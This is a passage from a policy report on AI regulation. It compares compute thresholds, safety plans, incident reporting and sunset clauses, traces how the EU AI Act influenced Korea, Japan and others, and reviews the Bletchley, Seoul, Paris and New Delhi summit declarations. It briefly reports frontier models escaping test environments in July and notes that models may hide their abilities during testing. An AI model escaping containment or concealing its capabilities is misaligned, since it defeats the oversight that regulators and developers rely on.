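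China's ministries have repeatedly issued rules for new uses of AI without a new statute, which shows that delegated powers can be used quickly. They also face less outside scrutiny than the Commission, so their speed comes with less accountability.

Standards let engineers supply details that legislators would probably get wrong, but a law that depends on them can't work properly until they are ready. The EU's high-risk rules ran into this problem. Their dates are now fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. With fixed dates, companies with staff on the standards committees can no longer delay the law by working slowly, but some companies may have to comply without a finished standard.

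A code of practice is usually quicker to write than a standard, and revising one should be easier than amending the Act. But the general wording that makes a code adaptable can leave companies unsure what it requires. In October 2026, 15 months after the drafters finished the EU's code for general-purpose models, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret a single commitment in the code. The commitment requires a company to say who oversees risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it. The study offers a detailed checklist for doing so.

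### Sandboxes and sunset clauses

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial. For example, a company might test diagnostic software in two hospitals while a regulator watches what goes wrong and advises the company on how to comply. The regulator learns about the technology before deciding what to require of everyone, which Collingridge's dilemma makes difficult.

There is little evidence yet on how well the EU's AI sandboxes work. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that member states were supposed to set them up by August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus gave them another year. Sandboxes seem best suited to products with a narrow purpose and a limited number of users. They are less suitable for a frontier model that might break out of its test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July. A model can't have a limited trial once its developer has published the weights.

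A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the duties to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits would expire three years after enactment, as would the ban on state laws about developing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make the trade between federal duties and state powers politically acceptable.

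The draft's three-year term would have given Congress only one useful report on how the law was working. If Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, companies would have had until January 2028 to publish their plans and hire auditors, and the law would have expired in January 2030. Officials would have reported to Congress each January from 2028. The first report would have come too early to cover many audits, and the third too late to help legislators decide whether to renew the law.

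Expiry also favors whoever gains from inaction. If a divided Congress fails to vote, the duties end even if most members still support them. The draft reduces this danger by ending the ban on state laws at the same time, which gives companies that want to keep the ban a reason to seek renewal. A compulsory review after three years would be safer where losing the rule could do serious harm, because the duties would continue if Congress did nothing.

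### Safety plans that companies write

Several laws and draft laws require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a test the same week without waiting for a legislature. This approach suits a technology that its developers understand better than officials do.

But the company also decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, it would choose its own risk thresholds and could change them if it published the new plan and its reasons within 30 days. A company whose model failed one of its own tests could therefore relax the test, release the model and explain the change up to a month later. It would have to publish its risk assessment by the day of release, but could leave out trade secrets and details that might endanger security.

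The draft deals with this problem better than a simple duty to publish. Every six months, a licensed auditor would judge whether the plan was adequate, not just whether the company followed it. The auditor would have access to staff and unredacted records, and could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Commerce Department could also write rules on how companies set their thresholds. However, the draft defines risk control as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a company expecting $100 billion in benefits could argue that a 5% chance of $1 trillion in damage is acceptable, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The people harmed might not be the ones who benefit.

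### Reporting incidents

Legislators can require incident reports without predicting what will go wrong. The draft covers stolen model weights, loss of control over a model and failures of its safeguards. Its deadlines match those in California's law.

Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong. Reports of near misses can still prevent later accidents, as they do in aviation, but they can't undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. The company also has to notice the incident and be willing to report it. Taken literally, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" could include every successful jailbreak, and officials might miss a serious report among thousands of trivial ones. A definition that is too narrow would leave out serious incidents. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, is among those who doubt that the EU's rules cover internal testing, whereas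 the American draft expressly provides for reports about internal use.

Under the draft, officials would keep individual reports confidential and publish only combined, anonymous information once a year. This would make companies more willing to be frank, but outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had acted on a particular warning.

### Leaving the decision to officials

Under executive discretion, officials decide case by case. This is the fastest method, as the June export controls on Anthropic's models showed. It also adapts most easily, because officials can respond to dangers that no legislator thought of.

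But companies can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen. Mario Mariniello of Bruegel told the same interviewer as Martens that uncertainty, including about how to comply, is a much harder problem for companies than regulation itself. The uncertainty doesn't affect all companies equally. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing models to selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework.

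Courts offer limited protection when an order can cause harm within days and officials can withdraw it before a judge rules. The temporary restrictions that the Center for American Progress proposes could expire after, say, 30 days unless officials publish their reasons and a judge confirms the restrictions. Officials would keep much of their ability to act quickly.

### Comparing the designs

These designs work better together than alone. A compute threshold can pick out companies for closer attention, auditors can check their safety plans, and incident reports can reveal what the plans missed. An emergency power can deal with urgent dangers. Legislators should make the parts that go out of date fastest, such as numbers and tests, the easiest to change. They should put the right to appeal and the duty to publish decisions in the statute, because officials in a hurry have the most reason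 to drop them.

In the table, speed means how quickly a rule can adapt to new technology, and accountability means how well outsiders can see and challenge decisions.

| Design | Speed | Predictability | Accountability | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Low: the EU's figure dates from 2023 | High: developers can calculate it before training | High: the number is public and outsiders can estimate compute | Low: distillation and computing at the time of use get around it |
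| Capability test | Medium: testers can add new tests once they know how | Low: results come after training | Medium: procedures can be public even if questions are secret | Medium: training methods don't matter, but models may hide abilities |
| Delegated power | Medium: it needs no new statute, but officials may disagree | Medium: details can change | Medium: legislators can object | Medium: officials can close loopholes |
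| Technical standard | Low: committees take years | High once finished | Low: company engineers do much of the writing | Medium: precise tests are easy to check but also to design around |
| Code of practice | Medium: drafting takes months | Medium: general wording needs interpretation | Medium: many groups can comment | Medium: a company can refuse to sign, but its legal duties remain |
| Sandbox | High: the regulator can adjust a trial as it runs | Medium: later rules may differ | Low: one company deals with one regulator | Low: only willing companies take part |
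| Sunset clause | Medium: it forces a decision, but on a fixed date | Low: nobody knows whether legislators will renew the rule | High: legislators must vote to keep it | Low: companies can wait for it to expire |
| Safety plan | High: the company can revise it at any time | Medium: officials may find it inadequate | Medium: the public can read most of it | Low without auditors: the company sets its own bar |
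| Incident reporting | Medium: it covers new failures, but only after they happen | High: deadlines are fixed | Medium: officials get details and the public gets summaries | Low: companies must report on themselves |
| Executive discretion | High: officials can act within days | Low: criteria may be secret | Low: courts may have no time to rule | High for closed models, low for open weights people have downloaded |

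## Do AI rules spread across borders or get evaded?

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They forecast that parts of the EU's planned AI law would spread in both of the ways Bradford described: companies would apply them worldwide, and other states would copy them. They thought the companies most likely to do so were large American firms selling systems that would be high-risk under the Act. Nobody can check that yet, because the duties for most of these systems now start in December 2027. The prediction about other states is easier to check, because several have passed AI laws since the EU did.

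### What South Korea borrowed

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than five months after the EU's AI Act came into force. The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the two laws. Later Korean rules fill in the details.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Korea's AI Basic Act |
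|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine, including social scoring | None |
| Strictly regulated uses | Parts of regulated products, and eight listed areas | Ten listed areas, including drinking water and nuclear safety |
| Duties for those uses | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy and security | Risk management, explanation of results, user protection, human oversight, records |
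| Check before launch | By the company or, in some cases, an independent assessor | The company decides whether its system is covered, and can ask the ministry |
| Generated content | Chatbot notices, machine-readable marks, deepfake labels | Advance notice to users, labels on generated content |
| Threshold for the largest models | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

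The two laws look most alike in their lists of regulated uses. Both cover hiring, credit, schools and police use of biometric data, and both require a risk plan, human oversight and records for those uses.

Some of the similarity between South Korea's AI law and the EU's AI Act has other origins. The Korean law, translated by CSET as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines an AI system as one that infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying autonomy. The EU's definition is very similar, but both follow the OECD's. An analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, finds provisions in the Korean law that resemble Canada's AI bill as well as the EU's Act. The Canadian bill, which never became law, used the term "high-impact", as Korea's law does. Korean legislators introduced their first comprehensive AI bill in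 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the AI Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT listed the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and California's threshold of 10²⁶, and chose the higher one.

### What it left out

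Korea left out the most expensive parts of the EU's law: the bans, the independent assessments and the large fines. The EU's highest fixed fine is about 2,000 times Korea's, and the EU can go higher for large companies. Korean officials have also read their law narrowly. They count only fully automated systems as high-impact, and in January 2026 they said no domestic service qualified, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. They thought no model anywhere met the test for the largest models either. Besides compute, that test also covers state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. By September, companies had asked the ministry for only about ten rulings on whether a system was high-impact, Seoul Shinmun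 reported.

Korea also gave companies at least a year without fines, and generally without investigations. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* that the reasons included delays to the EU's law and Korean companies' requests for more time. According to IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, ministry documents say the intended effect was "identical to a regulatory moratorium". In this case a European delay spread to Korea, which the theory of the Brussels effect doesn't predict.

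Lawyers disagree about how closely the Korean law follows the EU's. Eichen, in *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, describes it as following the EU's law and Colorado's. Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea’s New AI Law*, call the similarities superficial and think the law is closer to an American executive order that promotes AI. They overstate the difference when they write that the law has no specific duties on transparency or record-keeping, because it requires both for high-impact systems. But they are right that the Korean rules cost companies much less to meet than the EU's. Korea seems to have taken the law's outline partly from the EU and decided for itself how much protection to provide.

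Bradford expected exporters that already met EU rules to lobby their own governments for the same rules. Korean companies mostly did the opposite. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 AI start-ups said they weren't ready for Korea's new AI law. A start-up leader asked why Korea had to go first, according to The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*.

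Companies sometimes want a European clause if it reduces their duties. In October 2026, a Korean business federation asked the ministry to place responsibility for the risks on whoever turns an ordinary AI system into a high-impact one. The EU has a similar rule, according to 조's *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*.

Korean legislators introduced nine amendments to the AI Basic Act in six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security, and another would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling.

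### Japan looks to California

Japan started much further from the EU's approach. Its 2025 law has chapters on general principles, basic measures, a national plan and a headquarters for AI strategy, but none on penalties (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). It has no risk levels or list of regulated uses. One article requires companies that use AI to cooperate with the government, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* calls companies' obligations limited. Officials believed rigid rules would soon be obsolete and might hold back innovation (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*).

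Eighteen months later the government wanted more power. Some providers had not cooperated with its inquiries, and on 27 November 2026 a government panel presented a draft amendment. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), the new duties would cover only powerful services, domestic or foreign, with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to report serious harm.

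The government would first recommend a correction, then order one, and could punish a company only for disobeying the order or refusing to supply information. The newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $627,000), roughly 30 times Korea's maximum, though the draft gives no figure. The draft leaves technical details to guidelines so that officials can update them as models change.

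Japan's draft refers to California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. These explicit references are better evidence of copying than a similar clause alone would be. They show Japan learning from American states whose laws the Trump administration has tried to override. But Japan's government doesn't plan to send a bill to parliament until 2027.

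At the same time, a Japanese government council is looking for other regulations that hinder the use of AI and plans to recommend changes around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. While the EU requires a public summary of training data, a Japanese panel approved a non-binding code in August 2026. Companies can either follow the code or explain publicly why they won't, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data*.

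### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. Like the EU, Vietnam gives older systems extra time to comply, with the longest period for those in health, education and finance.

The bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 is closer to the EU's AI Act. It would ban uses with "excessive" risk, regulate a list of high-risk ones, and allow fines of 50 million reais or 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue. It would also make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training, which the AI Act does not require. Brazil's earlier data protection law also drew on an EU law, the GDPR.

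### Does the EU lead or learn?

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, offers "experimentalist governance", a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, as an alternative to the Brussels effect. In this theory, governments face the same problem without knowing which rules work, so each tries its own, watches the others and copies selectively. No government sets the standard for everyone. Crum expects the EU to change its rules in response to other countries' experience as much as they change theirs in response to the EU's.

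Crum gives two main reasons. First, the AI Act mostly sets procedures. It requires companies to manage risks but leaves much of the detail to standards and codes, so other countries have few finished rules to copy. The bans are an exception, and Crum thought other countries might well adopt them, but Korea adopted none. Second, AI applications are easier to adapt to each market than social networks, which need users everywhere to share one service.

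The second reason is convincing for applications but less so for the underlying models, which are expensive to duplicate. Crum also predicted that the market would be less concentrated than the one for online platforms. Companies can indeed replace one model with another fairly easily, but only a few developers compete to build the most advanced models.

Some evidence suggests that the EU learns from others. Biden's executive order used a compute threshold in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on one in December. This could be a coincidence, because both governments were listening to many of the same researchers. The safety frameworks that companies write under the EU's code of practice are stronger evidence. Anthropic published one in September 2023, before the EU had agreed on its duties for general-purpose models. The EU turned an American company's voluntary practice into a way of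 complying with its law, and California later required a similar document.

Korea and Japan fit Crum's account better than Bradford's, since both compared several foreign laws and chose among them, while Brazil's bill is closer to Bradford's. Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the EU's law would influence other countries, but its strictest parts have not spread far.

### What companies did in Europe

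Lancieri and colleagues cite delays by Apple and Meta as a sign that the AI Act may not become a global standard, but the dates and the laws involved complicate that interpretation.

| Company | What it did | When | Main European law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Let users worldwide keep chats out of training, and gave Europeans a separate form to object | April 2023 | GDPR, after Italy blocked ChatGPT |
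| Google | Opened its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months after a launch in 180 countries | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Apple | Withheld its Apple Intelligence features from iPhones in the EU | June 2024 to March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta | Withheld Llama models that handle images | From July 2024 | GDPR |

The AI Act was not the deciding issue in any of these cases, and its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The cases show that European law can delay AI products, but they are weak evidence about the Act itself. Companies may also have had other reasons for the delays. Apple was releasing its features gradually elsewhere, and a company that dislikes a law has an interest in blaming it for a delay.

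OpenAI's response combined two of the choices in the earlier numerical example. It offered a switch for chat history everywhere because doing so costs little. It limited the objection form to Europeans, who had a legal right to object. OpenAI may have planned the switch before the Italian order, but announced it three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy.

Separate versions of AI applications for different countries look likely to become common. The International Trade Administration advises American companies to prepare notices in Korean and labels for generated content. These are cheap to add for a single market, but many such changes add up. Frederico Costa, who works on AI policy at Amazon Web Services, said in October 2026 that the differences between countries' rules often cost companies more than the rules themselves, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). He also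 said he often cites Korea's year of guidance as an example to governments writing AI laws. Amazon has an interest in light enforcement, but his use of the example is one way Korea's approach could spread without a large market behind it.

### Open weights ignore borders

Regulators have most control over a product that a known company sells in their territory. In February 2025, Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so anyone in Korea could still download and run the model. Someone who runs it on their own machine sends no data to China, which solves the privacy problem, but regulators also can't control that use with a safety rule aimed at the developer.

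Meta's case shows that legal restrictions are a weak way to keep a model file out of a region. The company's licence for its image-handling Llama models, first published in September 2024, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU. The restriction works on large companies with legal departments, but a student in Lyon can still obtain a copy.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies choose these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called their use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended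 keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American alternatives.

American law allows these companies to use the models, but the trend makes evasion easier. If Congress required every frontier developer to submit to outside audits, a Chinese laboratory with no American office could ignore the law, and American companies could keep using its weights. Congress could put the duty on users instead, as the House chairs propose for federal contractors, but it would then have to supervise thousands of companies that did not train the model and can't explain how it was tested.

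The EU has a similar problem with companies that adapt a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally takes on a model developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴. Fine-tuning it would typically take less than 3×10²², so most companies that adapt it stay far below the limit.

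Open weights can also carry one country's rules into another. Chinese developers train their models to avoid answers that Chinese regulators forbid, and foreign users who download the weights get those restrictions too. But retraining can remove them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

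### Tariffs and chips

The United States has tried to stop European digital rules from spreading by threatening trade measures. In August 2025 Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. In December the US trade representative's office named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return.

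It is hard to find a European AI rule that changed mainly because of this pressure. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, probably mainly for other reasons, and the postponement did not change its duties for frontier models. The threats may have had more effect on countries that were still deciding what to do, but this is hard to check because a government that drops an idea before publishing it leaves no evidence.

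Chip controls limit what foreign developers can train, whatever their government decides, while a tariff threat puts pressure on another government to change its law. Chips can't be downloaded, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But the controls contain no safety rule, so a Chinese laboratory that tests its models carefully loses access along with one that doesn't.

These controls also had a gap, because Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more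 if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026).

That would slow the most advanced Chinese models, but it would do much less to small ones. Suppose a laboratory has only 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity. It performs 4×10¹⁷ operations a second and can train a model that needs 3.6×10²⁴ operations, such as the small model in the earlier threshold example, in

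(3.6×10²⁴) ÷ (4×10¹⁷) = 9×10⁶ seconds ≈ 104 days

The controls can't affect models that developers have already published, so American officials have almost no influence over who uses the last powerful Chinese model. They do have some influence over how soon the next one appears.

### A race to the bottom, or to the top?

Governments have loosened and tightened AI rules at the same time, mostly on different subjects. They have weakened or delayed rules against unfair treatment by ordinary AI systems. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law, and Korea suspended most enforcement. Meanwhile, governments have tightened rules for the most capable models. California and New York passed laws on these models, the EU gained the power to enforce its own rules, the US federal government began to review models before release, and Japan proposed penalties.

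AI regulation is not in a general race to the bottom or to the top. The weaker rules on hiring and lending look more like a race to the bottom, since companies in several countries complained about costs and governments worried about losing investment. But each government also had its own reasons. Colorado's legislators faced a lawsuit, and the EU's standards were late. Korea is the only case with a reported link to another government's delay.

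Some of the similarity between countries' stricter rules for frontier models may come from shared alarm rather than copying. Mythos's hacking ability in April 2026 and the escapes from test environments in July alarmed many governments at once, and they might have acted in much the same way without looking at each other. But shared alarm can't explain everything, because California's law and the EU's code came before both events, and Japan's draft refers directly to American state laws.

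Korea will soon provide a better test of whether one government's delay prolongs another's. Its year without fines can end in January 2027, but officials have said they may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. One possible reason to extend it is that the EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

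## What did governments agree at the AI summits?

Korean officials have said that international standards will help them decide how long to wait before fining companies. Governments have looked for common ground on AI at four summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced a declaration that is not legally binding.

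### How a summit works

The summits have no founding treaty and no formal procedure for choosing a host. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers from the Swiss communications and foreign ministries, describes an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts. The current host has the main say in who hosts next, so Switzerland had to persuade India to support it for the 2027 summit, which other countries also wanted. Swiss officials kept in close touch with their Indian counterparts from December 2024 and helped chair India's working groups. President Guy Parmelin announced the Geneva summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

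The host chooses the theme and the guests and pays much of the cost. The Swiss papers put Britain's costs at about 43 million francs. A host can save money by inviting ministers instead of presidents and prime ministers, who need more security, but a meeting of ministers attracts less attention.

Officials write most of the declaration before the leaders arrive. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU member states had the Paris text three days before the summit opened. They received the New Delhi draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February 2026, with the number of countries still blank. A leader who dislikes the text at that stage can do little except refuse to endorse it. Endorsing it is easy, because no parliament has to ratify it and nobody checks whether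 a government acts on it.

If a summit host wants every major power to sign a text, the text can be no stronger than the most reluctant one will accept. Suppose a promise about dangerous models can be rated from 0 (good wishes) to 10 (inspectors who can stop a release). Country A would sign anything up to 8, country B up to 5, and country C up to 2. All three will sign only a text rated 2 or lower. If the host lets C stay away, the text can be rated as high as 5, but it then covers only the developers in A and B.

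Whether the weak or the stricter text is better depends on C's share of frontier developers. If C has half of them, a crude count gives 2 × 100% = 2 for the weak text and 5 × 50% = 2.5 for the stricter one. If C has 70%, the stricter text scores 5 × 30% = 1.5. This count leaves out the business that C might gain by having looser rules than the others. Almost all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a summit host has good reason to want both countries to sign, but the two governments rarely want the same thing.

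Drafters can also hide a disagreement by using wording that each government interprets in its own way. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in the Bletchley Declaration, which is about three pages long.

### Bletchley Park: a warning that China signed

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and wanted it to draw attention to the risks of fast-improving models. The 28 countries and the EU that took part warned in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

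The governments traced this harm to misuse and problems of control, and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the dangers hard to predict.

The declaration's promises were much more modest than its warning, and it set no limit on what a company may build. Governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which might differ "based on national circumstances". They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and control dangerous abilities.

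The British government emphasized that both the United States and China had agreed to the text, and called this a world first in a press release (UK government, 2023). China's signature mattered for two reasons. Chinese companies were the most likely to catch up with American ones, so an agreement without China would have left out the main competitor to the United States. Signing also put on record that the Chinese government considered catastrophic harm from AI possible and thought countries should deal with it together, which made it harder for opponents of regulation elsewhere to claim that China didn't care about the risks. But China gave up very little by signing, since it remained free to write its own rules.

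On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met ten AI companies and discussed working together to test new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Testing means letting officials examine valuable models closely and share sensitive results, which the American and British governments were unlikely to do with China present. Britain's agreements to test models before release came from this meeting, not from the declaration that everyone signed.

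### Seoul: thresholds and company promises

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. It was smaller and attracted less attention than the first, but its texts were more specific. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the same ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' declaration, again without China. They also promised to coordinate their research on AI safety in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

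Ministers from a larger group met the next day. Twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI*. A threshold might be, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon before its developer had to add safeguards. The ministers did not set any thresholds at the meeting.

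Companies went further than governments. On 21 May 2024, 16 of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In its announcement, the UK government highlighted two signatories from outside the usual group, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MLex (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not signatories.

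Each company that agreed to the Seoul summit's commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policies, has eight clauses on what companies should do.

| Clause | What the company promises | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether to use tests by outsiders |
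| II | Set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explain them, and check how close a model comes | Where the thresholds lie, with "input" from trusted outsiders such as its home government |
| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights | Which safeguards to use |
| IV | Continue with a model only if the remaining risk is below the threshold; if no safeguard achieves this, don't develop or release it | How large the remaining risk is |
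| V | Keep improving its methods for clauses I to IV | How fast |
| VI | Make particular staff responsible and give them enough resources | How much is enough |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out clauses I to VI | Which dangerous or commercially sensitive details to leave out |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in judging the risks and the framework | Whether outsiders take part at all |

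Clauses II to IV work together. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to enable more than 100 additional people to carry out a certain kind of attack. Its tests suggest that without safeguards the model would enable 1,000 people to do so. If the safeguards stop 95% of them, 50 remain, and the company can release the model. If testers then find a jailbreak that means the safeguards stop only 80%, 200 remain, and the company must improve the safeguards or withhold the model.

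In practice, few companies could put such exact numbers on a risk, and the text also lets them define thresholds by a model's abilities or by how people will use it. The important requirement is that a company must choose its threshold in advance and publish it, because a company that decides only after seeing its test results can always find reasons to call the remaining risk acceptable.

However, a company can loosen its own thresholds if it publishes the change and its reasons, as under the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Clause II partly remedies this by saying that thresholds should be consistent with relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined. Shared thresholds like those the ministers promised would have given this clause some force, but the Paris statement nine months later contained none.

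Even so, the commitments were the most concrete result of the four summits. Each company was to publish a framework with thresholds it chose itself. The EU's code of practice later had the same basic design and gave regulators a way to challenge the company's choices.

### Paris: investment, and two missing signatures

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and invited people from more than 100 countries. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, opened it together. French organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI industry, according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News, 2025). Macron advertised France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centres. According to the Swiss papers, participants outbid each other with investment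 promises worth hundreds of billions.

The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with a list of signatories, has six priorities, including narrower digital divides, less concentrated markets, sustainable energy use and better jobs. The signatories welcomed a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and an observatory on AI's use of energy. They gave one short paragraph to trust and safety, in which they praised the earlier summits and took note of the company commitments. They did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm.

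In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the administration's aims as making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI and helping workers benefit from it. Vance said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), and compared AI to the invention of the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025).

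The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, though Climate Action later counted 61 countries. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson said the text offered too little practical clarity about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The American objection was probably close to the opposite, because the US government wanted American companies to dominate the world market and the text called for less concentrated markets and more coordination of governance.

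The need to satisfy the most reluctant country doesn't fully explain why summit texts are weak. In the earlier example, a host that lets that country leave can write something stricter. France went ahead without the Americans, but its text, though longer than the Bletchley Declaration's list of promises, was no stricter about dangerous models. France could have asked the remaining signatories for more on safety, but it preferred to ask for other things.

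### New Delhi: 92 endorsements and no mention of risk

India organised the AI Impact Summit around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in full, covers all seven. Its products include a charter on spreading access to computing and other basic AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy, and a shared library of tools and tests for making AI trustworthy.

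The signatories mostly "take note of" these products, a weaker commitment than adopting them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration, while "risk" and "safety" don't occur at all. The change is clearest in a sentence that seems to be based on one from Bletchley. In 2023, governments called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of the potential risks. In 2026, they said that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

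The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the Trump administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration doesn't propose any global governance. The word "governance" occurs five times in the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign, and never in the New Delhi declaration. India's draft had also contained no commitments that could restrict an American company, and the final text mentions respect for national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures".

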